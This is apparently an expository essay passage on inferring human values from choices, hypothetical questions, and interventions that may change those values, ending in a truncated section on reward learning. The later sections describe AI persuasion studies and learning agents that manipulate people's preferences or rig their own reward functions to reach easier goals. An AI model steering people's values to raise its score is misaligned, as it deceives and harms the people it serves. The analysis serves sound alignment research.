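| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown those texts | Someone clicks the wrong button |
| No confounding | What people see is unrelated to how they would choose | Users write their own requests |
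| Positivity | Every combination of request and responses has some chance of appearing | Responses that are both complete and short hardly ever occur |

Confounding is easy to miss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose half of all users are experts, and 80 percent of experts but only 30 percent of other users would choose a technical answer to a certain question. If the company showed this question to randomly chosen users, 55 percent would pick the technical answer. But if experts make up 90 percent of those who ask it themselves, the company will see 75 percent pick it and overestimate how much other users want technical answers.

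Random assignment removes this bias because a person's expertise no longer affects which question they see. The two groups still disagree, though, and the 55 percent figure describes neither of them well. To describe each group accurately, the company also has to know who is an expert.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of confounding on a public dataset of chatbot response comparisons. In one part, judges compared the helpfulness of responses to ordinary requests. In the other, they compared the harmlessness of responses to requests meant to provoke harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added artificial labels for how each kind of judge would have rated the other kind of request. When the training data paired judges only with their own kind of request, all three reward models correctly predicted just under 55 percent of their judgements on the other kind. Accuracy rose as the requests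 were mixed, and a model designed to ignore the link between judges and requests did better than a standard one, except when the link was perfect.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee positivity, because it can only distribute the texts that exist. Another test varied how strongly truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated in the training responses. On new data where the two tended to conflict, the learned reward function got 64.5 percent of comparisons right if they had been unrelated in training, but only 57.8 percent if they had been strongly correlated. The remedy is to write responses that break the pattern, such as truthful ones that ignore the instructions, which is the same idea as showing someone a large blue box.

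If all the assumptions hold, the data determine how often people would choose one response over another. To infer values from these choices, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Under that formula, a response that 73 percent of people choose is worth 1 unit more than the alternative, and only such differences are identifiable. Errors also enter in this step from choices to values. If people pick responses that flatter them, a randomised experiment can precisely measure the effect of flattery on their choices, but it can't show whether they value flattery or are misled by it.

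### Changing people to fit the model

One can try to make people answer as the model predicts instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. They showed some people each section's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate one of these and use it to choose, and asked others a reworded question. To encourage answers based on partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how many choices each model predicted correctly with and without the intervention.

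| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants the numbers had large effects, even without instructions to use them. But this requires already knowing the reward function, so it can't help anyone trying to discover one. Training also worked well within the same game, but in a new game it worked only for partial return, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. Rewording the question had a moderate effect for partial return and none for regret. Apart from the first row, these results come from only nine or ten people per group.

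The researchers say they try to change only how people express their reward functions, not the reward functions themselves. They could keep the reward function fixed because they had taught everyone the points beforehand and removed participants who didn't understand them. They could also compare what an algorithm learned from the answers with the true points. In most cases, the interventions led to better reward functions. An exception was training people to use partial return in the original game. Their answers fitted the model much better, but the reward functions learned from them were comparatively poor, which the researchers attribute to rewards being difficult to identify from partial return.

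I read these results as evidence that the interventions shape answers. People trained to use partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret, but their choices followed both rules about equally often. So a close fit between answers and a model doesn't show that people endorse the model. Shaping answers can still be useful, just as asking everyone to report their height in centimetres makes the data easier to use without changing anyone's height.

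It is harder to know whether this works for people's own values, because there are no official points to check against. Suppose the canteen trains the worker to judge lunches by their immediate outcomes. She may start choosing cake more often, and a model based on partial return will predict her choices better than before. These choices are good evidence of what she likes to eat, because she was judging only the meal itself. But if the manager takes them as a measure of everything she values, she will seem not to care how she feels in the afternoon.

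Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting and combining both kinds of answer. Answers based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

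## Asking what people would want under other conditions

The canteen manager can also ask the office worker about conditions she isn't in. Nobody then has to move the cake or print a notice about caffeine, but it becomes harder to know whether her answer is right. How far anyone could check it depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | What would you take if the cake were on the back shelf? | Move the cake and see |
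| Counterfactual | What would you have taken last Tuesday if you had known about the caffeine? | Only a comparison between groups |
| Idealised | What would you want after full reflection? | None |

To check hypothetical answers, the manager can ask a random half of the customers what they would take if the cake were moved, and actually move it for the other half. If 40 percent of the first half say they would take cake and 40 percent of the second half take it, the answers are right on average. One person's answer is harder to check, because someone who has said she would take fruit may later take it just to be consistent.

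A counterfactual question is about an occasion that has passed, so it belongs to Pearl's level of imagining. Suppose the manager told a random half of last Tuesday's customers about the caffeine, and 40 percent of them took cake, compared with 60 percent of the others. If learning about the caffeine never leads anyone to choose cake, a third of the uninformed cake eaters would have chosen something else had they known. But some customers may want caffeine, so the share could be anywhere from a third to all of them. The worker may be right that she would have taken fruit, but no experiment can confirm it.

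The manager could arrange for the worker to sleep well or talk to a nutritionist, and then see what she chooses. That would show what she wants when she is rested or has had advice. Nobody can arrange full reflection, because there is no way to observe that a person has finished reflecting, and people disagree about what good reflection involves.

### Regret as a normative assumption

These questions are worth asking because people call some of their own choices mistakes. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* notes that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that an old ambition was more a social script than a value of their own. If someone says every morning that last night's hour on the app was a mistake, she is separating her values from her errors. An observer of her behaviour can't do that without a normative assumption.

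In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposes that the observer could assume such regret is accurate. No observation could support this assumption, so he treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way of discovering one that is already defined.

In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Let α be how much more they value the sword than the phone. Let h_s be how much more they value saying "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword, and h_i the same after getting the phone. Armstrong considers only a fully rational planner and a fully anti-rational one, which always does the worst thing. Their words then imply:

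- if they are rational, h_s ≥ 0 ≥ h_i
- if they are anti-rational, h_s ≤ 0 ≤ h_i

α appears in neither line, because the person chose only what to say. A rational person who prefers the phone might enjoy telling people that they like swords. If we assume expressed regret is accurate, α must be at least 0, so the person values the sword at least as much as the phone. But they could still be anti-rational, in which case they want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie.

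Armstrong next lets the person influence which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, they are probably rational. They could also be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about speaking, but that planner is more complicated. A preference for simple explanations therefore helps once the assumption about regret has ruled out the sign-flipped decomposition.

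Regret isn't always accurate. Someone may praise a present because the relative who gave it is in the room. One reader of Armstrong's post imagines a person who regrets every choice, whose regret would be no evidence of their preferences. People can also regret an outcome without having made a mistake, as when it rains after a forecast of sunshine. An observer could assume that regret is accurate only in the right contexts, but Armstrong concedes that describing those contexts is complicated, which makes it hard to rely on simplicity. He suggests asking people when they think their regret is genuine, though the observer then has to assume that those answers are accurate too. He also warns that a machine relying on regret alone might simply minimise regret.

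### One short question at a time

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about their taste in music, but would be if a friend asked about it. He defines a one-step hypothetical as a short event, such as a question, an email or something on television, that would lead a person to imagine a situation and judge it. They don't have to answer aloud. The event must be the first of its kind in a short period, perhaps a week, so that it changes the person as little as possible.

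An AI system would estimate these judgements without asking most of the questions. Some questions would concern problems the person has never considered, such as what rights Neanderthals should have if someone found a living tribe. A reader asked whether such questions reveal a preference or force people to make one up. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, and that he expects unfamiliar questions to produce more contradictions than ordinary ones.

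Armstrong gives an example of these contradictions in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019). A person would give many different prices for a small violin, depending on the time of day and whether the question mentions that it is handmade. The prices average about 5.5, but that isn't obviously the right answer, because the person's evening self may represent them best, or "handmade" may produce only a passing warm feeling. Armstrong would use the person's preferences about their own preferences to decide.

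Armstrong thinks that in practice an AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and spoiled further answers. A commenter objects that people's opinions usually improve as they think longer, so the first answers may be the spoiled ones. They disagree about which condition to treat as the standard, as in the choice between Monday's plan for Instagram and Tuesday's impulse. Armstrong's restriction to short questions limits how much the questioner can influence the person, but it doesn't show that first reactions are better.

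### Judging behaviour that never happened

Hypothetical questions can also let a machine learn which dangerous mistakes people dislike without having to make them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict what happens after each action and used it to make up sequences of behaviour. A user then labelled each step good, neutral or unsafe. The method was designed to produce behaviour with high, low or uncertain predicted ratings, as well as behaviour unlike any already shown. Behaviour wrongly predicted to get high ratings was especially useful, because it exposed errors that a machine would otherwise exploit.

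In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a map. During training it started near the goal, far from a trap in the opposite corner, but during testing it started near the trap. Methods that used only questions about the agent's real movements never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. The new method used questions about imagined positions all over the map. It correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

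The user in these tests was a program that answered from the true reward function, so it could judge even absurd scenes correctly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people can find unrealistic scenes hard to interpret. On the map, the method needed imagined movements that were impossible in the training environment, but in a car-racing game it worked best with realistic ones.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, and the researchers trained a network on the recordings to generate video of the arena. Contractors then spent 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of the generated videos. In an arena with a dangerous edge, the resulting agent ate two of three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls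 than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were the contractors' own.

But the researchers had told the contractors what to value. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and turn negative near the edge. The result shows that people can apply a given standard to imagined events, which is easier than predicting what they would want if the events were real.

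### What people say they would pay

The best-studied hypothetical question is how much someone would pay for something. To check the answers, researchers need a situation in which people pay real money and have no reason to misstate their price. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a common solution. A participant names the most she would pay for a bowl of soup, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy the soup at the drawn price. Suppose the soup is worth $3 to her. If she names $4, she might have to pay $3.50, and if she names $2, she might be unable to buy it for $2.50, so she does best to name $3.

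People usually name higher prices when they don't have to pay. Researchers call this *hypothetical bias*, and estimates of its size vary widely. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 percent on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, but a few very high ratios, up to 25, raised the mean to 2.60. Kanya and colleagues (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 across 50 papers.

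The bias grows with the amount people say they would pay. Murphy and colleagues' results suggest that people who say $10 would pay about $10, while those who say $32.50 would pay about half that. The best way to ask is less clear. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options instead of naming a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt, who sorted the methods differently, found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a price from choices among whole products.

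Researchers have also tried warning people about the bias before they answer. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that it helped to warn people, to ask how certain they were, and to tell them that their answers could have consequences. But in a more detailed review of warnings, *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies that tested a warning and published its wording. Only three clearly found that it worked, and four had mixed results.

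All of this treats real payments as the standard, as Murphy and colleagues explicitly do. That is reasonable for a shop that wants to predict sales. But suppose the app user says she would pay $10 for a program that blocks the app, then refuses to buy it at midnight with the phone in her hand. She may have overstated its value, or the refusal may have been the mistake.

Hypothetical answers can also be right on average and still mislead an experimenter about the effect of an intervention. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, writes a person's stated or real price as

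Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Here D is 1 if the experimenter applies the intervention, such as putting a sustainability label on the soup, and S is 1 if the payment is hypothetical. Suppose half of the people in each condition see the label, and the average prices are:

| | No label | Label | Effect of the label | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real payment | $4.50 | $5.50 | $1 | $5 |
| Hypothetical payment | $4 | $6 | $2 | $5 |

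The average price is $5 whether the stakes are real or hypothetical, so a simple comparison finds no hypothetical bias. But the label's effect is twice as large when the stakes are hypothetical. The difference between the two effects is β₃, and the experimenter can measure it only by varying both the label and the stakes. When Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and an intervention, the two measures of bias often led to different conclusions, and sometimes had opposite signs. So evidence that people report their average price correctly doesn't show that they can say how they would respond to a notice, a new default or a simpler form.

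### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People's explanations of their choices may be less reliable still. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters secretly gave them the face they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and readily explained why they had chosen it. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) presents the method as a way to test what people say about their own intentions, since an experimenter normally has nothing to compare it with. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants fail to notice the switch even after researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure.

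This is a problem for stated regret. A participant who happily accepts the face they rejected is like the person with the sword, except that we also know what they chose. Their choice and their lack of regret favour different faces. They may have been almost indifferent, in which case the conflict matters little. Or they may approve of whatever they believe they chose, which would make their satisfaction poor evidence of what they value. The experiment doesn't show that people would be as likely to miss a swapped job or spouse.

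People can also mispredict their own behavior and tastes. Participants in the social media experiment underestimated their own future use. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and expects to want apples tomorrow, but will in fact want oranges. Asking today would give the wrong answer about tomorrow, even if the person answered honestly. The post concludes that assessing preferences over time is better than assessing them at a single moment.

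### Situations that nobody is ever in

Some values, though, may not show in ordinary behaviour. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, considers people who care about both their own prosperity and how equal their society is. He assumes that at any given level of equality, people prefer more prosperity for themselves, and that no individual's choice noticeably affects society as a whole. Under these assumptions, he proves that a rational person's everyday choices look purely self-centred, however much they care about equality.

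An egalitarian and an egoist would both accept a higher salary, because one salary makes almost no difference to national inequality. If they could set the country's taxes, the egalitarian might give up some of her own income to make society more equal, while the egoist would not. Watching them at work wouldn't reveal this difference, and no experimenter can put them in charge of the tax system, but researchers can at least ask them in a survey what they would do.

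Experiments in which people divide small sums of money provide evidence that they care about others, but don't show how they would treat millions of strangers. So the case for asking people is strongest where their answers are hardest to check. Murphy and colleagues also found weak evidence that hypothetical bias is larger for public goods, such as a cleaner environment, than for things people buy for themselves.

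### Values after full reflection

*Ideal-advisor theories* in philosophy define what is good for a person by what an idealised advisor would want for them. In Peter Railton's account, it is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. The advisor's wishes for themselves aren't the standard, because the advisor and the actual person are in different positions. For example, a fully informed office worker has no use for a leaflet about caffeine, but she would want her uninformed self to read it.

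Such a theory would give us a single normative assumption for every choice, that an error is any departure from what the advisor would recommend. But to describe the advisor, we have to know which changes would correct the worker's errors and which would replace her values. If she wants fruit and gives in to cake when tired, removing her errors produces an advisor who recommends fruit, but under the sign-flipped decomposition it produces one who recommends cake. We can avoid this circularity by describing concretely the process that produces the advisor, such as a month of rest and reading, but then we need a reason to trust the resulting advisor.

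*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies a similar idea to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Armstrong describes one-step hypotheticals as a first tentative step in this direction. They concern what people as they are now would think of a new problem, not what they would think if they were smarter.

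A common objection is that different routes of reflection may lead to different values. If the worker studied nutrition and then cooking, she might come to see food mainly as fuel. If she studied cooking first, she might see it mainly as a pleasure, and she might be glad of her route either way. As with other data, full reflection identifies her values only if every acceptable route leads to the same answer. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised a related problem. A person may need to live a certain kind of life to appreciate it, but living it can change how they see every other life, so perhaps nobody could appreciate them all at once.

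One reply is to rely only on conclusions that all acceptable routes share. Both versions of the worker might want to sleep well, even if they disagree about lunch. This answer is only partial, and it covers less as we accept more routes.

Another reply, which follows the view in *We Don't Know Our Own Values*, is that reflection may teach people about values they already have. In the paper's example, someone enjoys escamoles, feels disgusted on learning that they are ant larvae, and later decides that the disgust is an automatic reaction to insects rather than evidence of what they value. If people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the same evidence leads to the same conclusion in any order, so two routes of reflection could disagree only if they supplied different evidence. But this reply assumes that the values stay fixed while the person learns about them, and the objection is that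 they may not.

We could also let the worker choose her own route, using her present standards for good reflection. But those standards may change as she reflects, so someone still has to decide whether the old or the new ones apply. Armstrong's short questions make routes less likely to diverge, but they don't correct errors she would recognise only after thinking for longer.

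## When an intervention changes the values it measures

A month of reading about nutrition might teach the office worker how to get what she already wants, or it might change what she wants. Simpler interventions might also change people's values, even when the experimenter has nothing to gain from doing so. We could learn about people's values from the notice about caffeine and the robot's question about the laptop only by assuming that those values stayed the same (the invariance assumption).

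Let R₀ be a person's reward function before an intervention and R₁ her reward function afterwards. The experimenter intervened because the person's ordinary behaviour couldn't identify R₀. The intervention adds only her response, p(R₁), so even an experimenter who knows the planner p exactly can recover only R₁. If R₁ = R₀ + Δ and Δ is unknown, every R₀ fits the response, because Δ could be R₁ − R₀ for any R₀.

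With the caffeine notice, the price she would pay for the cake fell from $4 to $2.50. Let v̂ be the $4, v₀ what the cake was worth to her under her old values, and v₁ the $2.50 it is worth to her now. Then

v₁ − v̂ = (v₀ − v̂) + (v₁ − v₀)

The left side is −$1.50. On the right, the first bracket is the error that the notice removed, and the second is the change in her values. The earlier calculation counted the whole $1.50 as error. But if she already knew about the caffeine, and the notice only put her off sweet things, the whole $1.50 is a change in taste. In that case she was right to buy the cake, and the notice made it worth less to her.

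### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterwards, these people used Facebook less than the control group did and put a lower price on access to it.

Because the break was randomly assigned, we know that it caused the drop. But as with the app user whose app was blocked for a month, we don't know whether the break corrected a mistake or changed what people wanted. If they missed Facebook less than they had expected, the earlier price was a mistake, which supports the researchers' suggestion that the usual measures overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. If their tastes changed, each price may have been right when they gave it.

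An analyst could avoid saying that values changed by adding "has recently taken a break" to the description of the state, much as Armstrong and Mindermann do to model manipulation. A single reward function then covers both prices. But this only redescribes the change, because someone who wants to know what Facebook is worth must still decide which state to ask about.

### Questions that change the answer

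Asking a question is a much milder intervention than four weeks offline, but it can also change what people do, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. To test for it, they have asked a random half of a group whether they intend to vote, give blood or exercise, and then compared what the two halves did. Reviews find that the question makes people slightly more likely to act, though the results vary and the published ones may exaggerate the effect.

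The effect of asking people about their intentions needn't involve their values. Someone who always meant to give blood may have forgotten to book an appointment until the question reminded them. Others may act because they don't want to contradict what they told the researcher. Either way, if an experimenter asks about intentions and then treats behaviour as an independent check, the two will agree more closely than if nobody had asked.

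### Do people come to like what they chose?

Most methods for measuring values ask people to choose, which is a serious problem if choosing changes what they like. The psychologist Jack Brehm reported in 1956 that it does. In his design, people rate or rank some items, choose between two they had placed close together, then rate or rank them all again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap *spread*, and many explain it as people justifying their decision to themselves.

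Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Their clearest example is an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds who rated three stickers, A, B and C, equally. Children who chose A over B then took B over C only 37 percent of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting B had made them like it less. When the experimenters gave children A instead of letting them choose, the children took B over C 53 percent of the time.

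But equal ratings don't mean that a child likes the stickers exactly the same amount. There are six possible orders of preference, and choosing A over B makes three of them likely: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of these, so if choices accurately reflect stable preferences, only a third of the children should choose B over C. If some choices are random, the figure should be between a third and a half, and 37 percent is within that range.

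The same thing happens with rankings. If someone ranks one art print seventh and another ninth, then chooses the ninth, the ranking was probably a little off, and a second attempt will tend to correct it whether or not the choice had any effect. To measure this, Chen and Risen had students rank 15 prints twice and choose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking and half after it. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart between the first ranking and the second.

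| | Chose before re-ranking | Chose after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing can't have caused the results in the right-hand column, because these students hadn't yet chosen. In the first experiment, the difference between the columns could easily be due to chance. In the second, where students knew they would receive the print they picked, the difference was a full place and narrowly missed statistical significance. Choosing may therefore have a real effect, perhaps about half as large as the traditional design would have suggested.

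Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that, under weak assumptions, stable preferences must produce spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, although part of it can be saved. The two experiments don't depend on the theorem, and later researchers have mostly accepted that they need a better control group.

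Studies with improved designs tend to find a small effect. A meta-analysis in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) put the average at about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the studies that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The change may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than following a computer's instructions.

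The main evidence on the other side comes from *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), which used lotteries with real money. People first chose between an original lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, decided at random. Whether they took the original therefore depended on the random pairing and didn't reveal how much they liked it. The 586 people who always took the better option then made eight choices, each between a different original lottery and a new one. Those who had earlier taken the originals picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had earlier turned them down.

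So an obvious choice seems to have no effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open what happens when people have to give something up, as they did in most of the positive studies. Unfortunately, choices of that kind also reveal the most about values. Amin and Singh's procedure for valuing the canteen's soup, for example, offers tickets closer and closer to the soup in value.

Suppose the soup is worth 0.61 to the worker at the start, and its value to her rises by 0.01 whenever she takes it and falls by 0.01 whenever she turns it down. After seven choices, the experimenter will conclude that it is worth between 0.617 and 0.625. That estimate is wrong for both the soup's value before the questions and its value after them, which is 0.64.

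### How far a conversation with an AI moves opinions

Persuasion is an intervention meant to change what people think, so studies of it give some idea of how far a conversation can move them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed a policy by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems raised agreement with the policy by about 13 percentage points. In the same experiment, elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance raised it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people by 4.7.

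An open attempt to persuade is a much stronger intervention than a passing remark. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

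Openness probably did not cause the difference, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots persuade people less when they disclose that they intend to. More likely, the covert group met few arguments because few people talk to a chatbot about economic policy very often. This is mildly reassuring about the side effects of an occasional question, but less so about interviews like Li and colleagues', which stayed on one subject throughout.

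People can change their opinions without changing their values. Someone may oppose a policy because she thinks it will hurt poor families, then support it after hearing that it will help them, while caring about poor families as much as before. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that much persuasion works like this. The more checkable factual claims a persuader made, the more people's opinions moved, and the AI systems made far more of these claims than humans did. When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of human length and speed, their advantage over the debaters disappeared. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, so a new opinion may serve the person's unchanged values worse than the old one did.

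An intervention may change people's behaviour without changing their values. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, people gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after an AI system tried to persuade them than after a neutral chat. Professional canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI system to explain what a donation achieves, so the people it persuaded may have learned about charities without becoming more generous. About four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

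### Trying to separate the change from the measurement

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked the control group for their opinions before and after the neutral chat, so any effect of being asked should cancel out when the two groups are compared. The comparison gives the average effect of persuasion, but not any one person's R₀, and it doesn't show whether beliefs or values changed.

A better-chosen comparison can sometimes separate a change in taste from the correction of an error. The canteen manager could also give the caffeine notice to customers who already know about the caffeine and so have no false belief to correct. If the price they would pay falls by 30 cents, the manager could attribute 30 cents of the other customers' $1.50 drop to a change in taste and the remaining $1.20 to error. This assumes that the notice affects both groups' tastes equally and doesn't remind the informed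 customers of something they tend to forget.

Another option is to wait and measure again. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people 5 to 10 months after their conversations about policy, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level they couldn't detect. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found 36 to 42 percent of the effect remaining after one month. Most people's opinions therefore seem to drift back. But waiting only shows how long a change lasts, not whether it was a change in values or in knowledge. A change can fade because someone forgot a fact or because a new taste wore off, and a fact that someone remembers can last as long as a real change in values.

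The experimenter could also try to reverse the intervention. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. Arguments in favour raised belief in it, and a later correction reversed the rise. Facts can guide the correction of a belief, but there is no such standard for correcting values. The correction is another intervention, and it restores R₀ only if its effect exactly cancels that of the first, which the experimenter would need to know R₀ to check.

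Smaller interventions help more predictably, but they provide less information. If the experimenter had stopped after five choices about the soup, the estimate would have been 0.594 to 0.625. That range includes both the 0.61 the worker started with and the 0.62 she had reached by then. The last two questions made the estimate more precise but wrong. The experimenter could also ask many customers one question each, and learn about the group instead of about her.

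### Whether there is a value to find

All of these remedies assume that R₀ existed before anyone tried to measure it. On the *constructed preference* view, people often form a preference only when someone asks them to choose, building it from whatever aspects of the situation they notice. Costella (2020), in *Behavioral Economics*, uses this view to criticise nudges, which are supposed to help people get what they already want. One of her examples is Michael, who is afraid of surgery until a doctor he trusts convinces him to have a minor operation, for which he is later grateful. He might have formed a different attitude with a different doctor, so it is unclear what prior preference the first doctor helped him satisfy. His gratitude doesn't show that he had one, since it may come from the same conversation.

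If Michael had no preference before he saw the doctor, then there was nothing for Δ to distort, and R₁ is the only answer, even though the doctor helped to shape it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that people construct their preferences, but say they do so from reasons and values. Those reasons and values may be more stable than the preferences built from them. Michael may have cared about his health and feared pain all along, and the doctor may only have changed how he weighed the two. If so, an experimenter would do better to study what he counts as a reason than to keep asking whether he wants the operation. But the weighing would still be a problem, because a reward function has to include the weights.

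A more direct reply is that many preferences are stable enough to measure, however people arrive at them. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, students who ranked the prints twice before choosing put them in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.86. Their first ranking also helped predict their choice even after Chen and Risen controlled for the second. That would be surprising if the students had made up a new preference each time, although the session was short and they may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

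How stable a person's values need to be depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Across both experiments, about a quarter of the students chose the print they had ranked ninth over the one they had ranked seventh. Similarly, the canteen manager may be able to establish that a customer prefers fruit to cake, but find that whether the customer prefers soup to bread depends on when she asks.

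## Why a system that learns by intervening may steer people

An experimenter who accidentally changes someone's values usually gains nothing from it. A system that learns what people value and is scored on providing it can gain a lot, because some values are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose such a system runs the canteen counter. The office worker wants fruit, which often sells out, so the system averages 4 points a day from serving her. If she came to prefer cake, which never sells out, it would average 9. The system would soon earn back any points it lost by advertising cake to her for a week, and the records would then show that it knew her wishes well and nearly always met them.

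A system that searches for whatever raises its score can end up manipulating a person without being programmed to, because the person's values affect the score.

### A child who chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. Its main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10, and one who adopts the doctor's gets 1.

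Let a history h be the record of everything the agent did and observed. A learning process is a rule P(R | h) that gives the probability of each reward function after each history. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

The history appears twice in the inner sum. It determines how much reward the agent gets and which reward function counts. The agent can therefore raise V by doing well at its goal or by producing a history that gives it an easier goal.

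Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, which it already knew, but its choice of whom to ask determines its career.

Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career it ends up with. Under the banker's reward function, asking her earns 9 points and asking the father earns 10. Under the doctor's, asking her earns 0 and asking the father earns 1. Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

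They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and an agent that had asked neither parent gave the two reward functions equal weight. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent never asked and went straight for the banker's money. This earned 4.9 under the equal weighting but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, by which going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

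### Revealing a fact or creating one

Let μ stand for the environment, including how each parent would answer. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule P(R | μ) links the environment to the right reward function, and

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then change only what it knows about μ. A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, which means that the expected reward function

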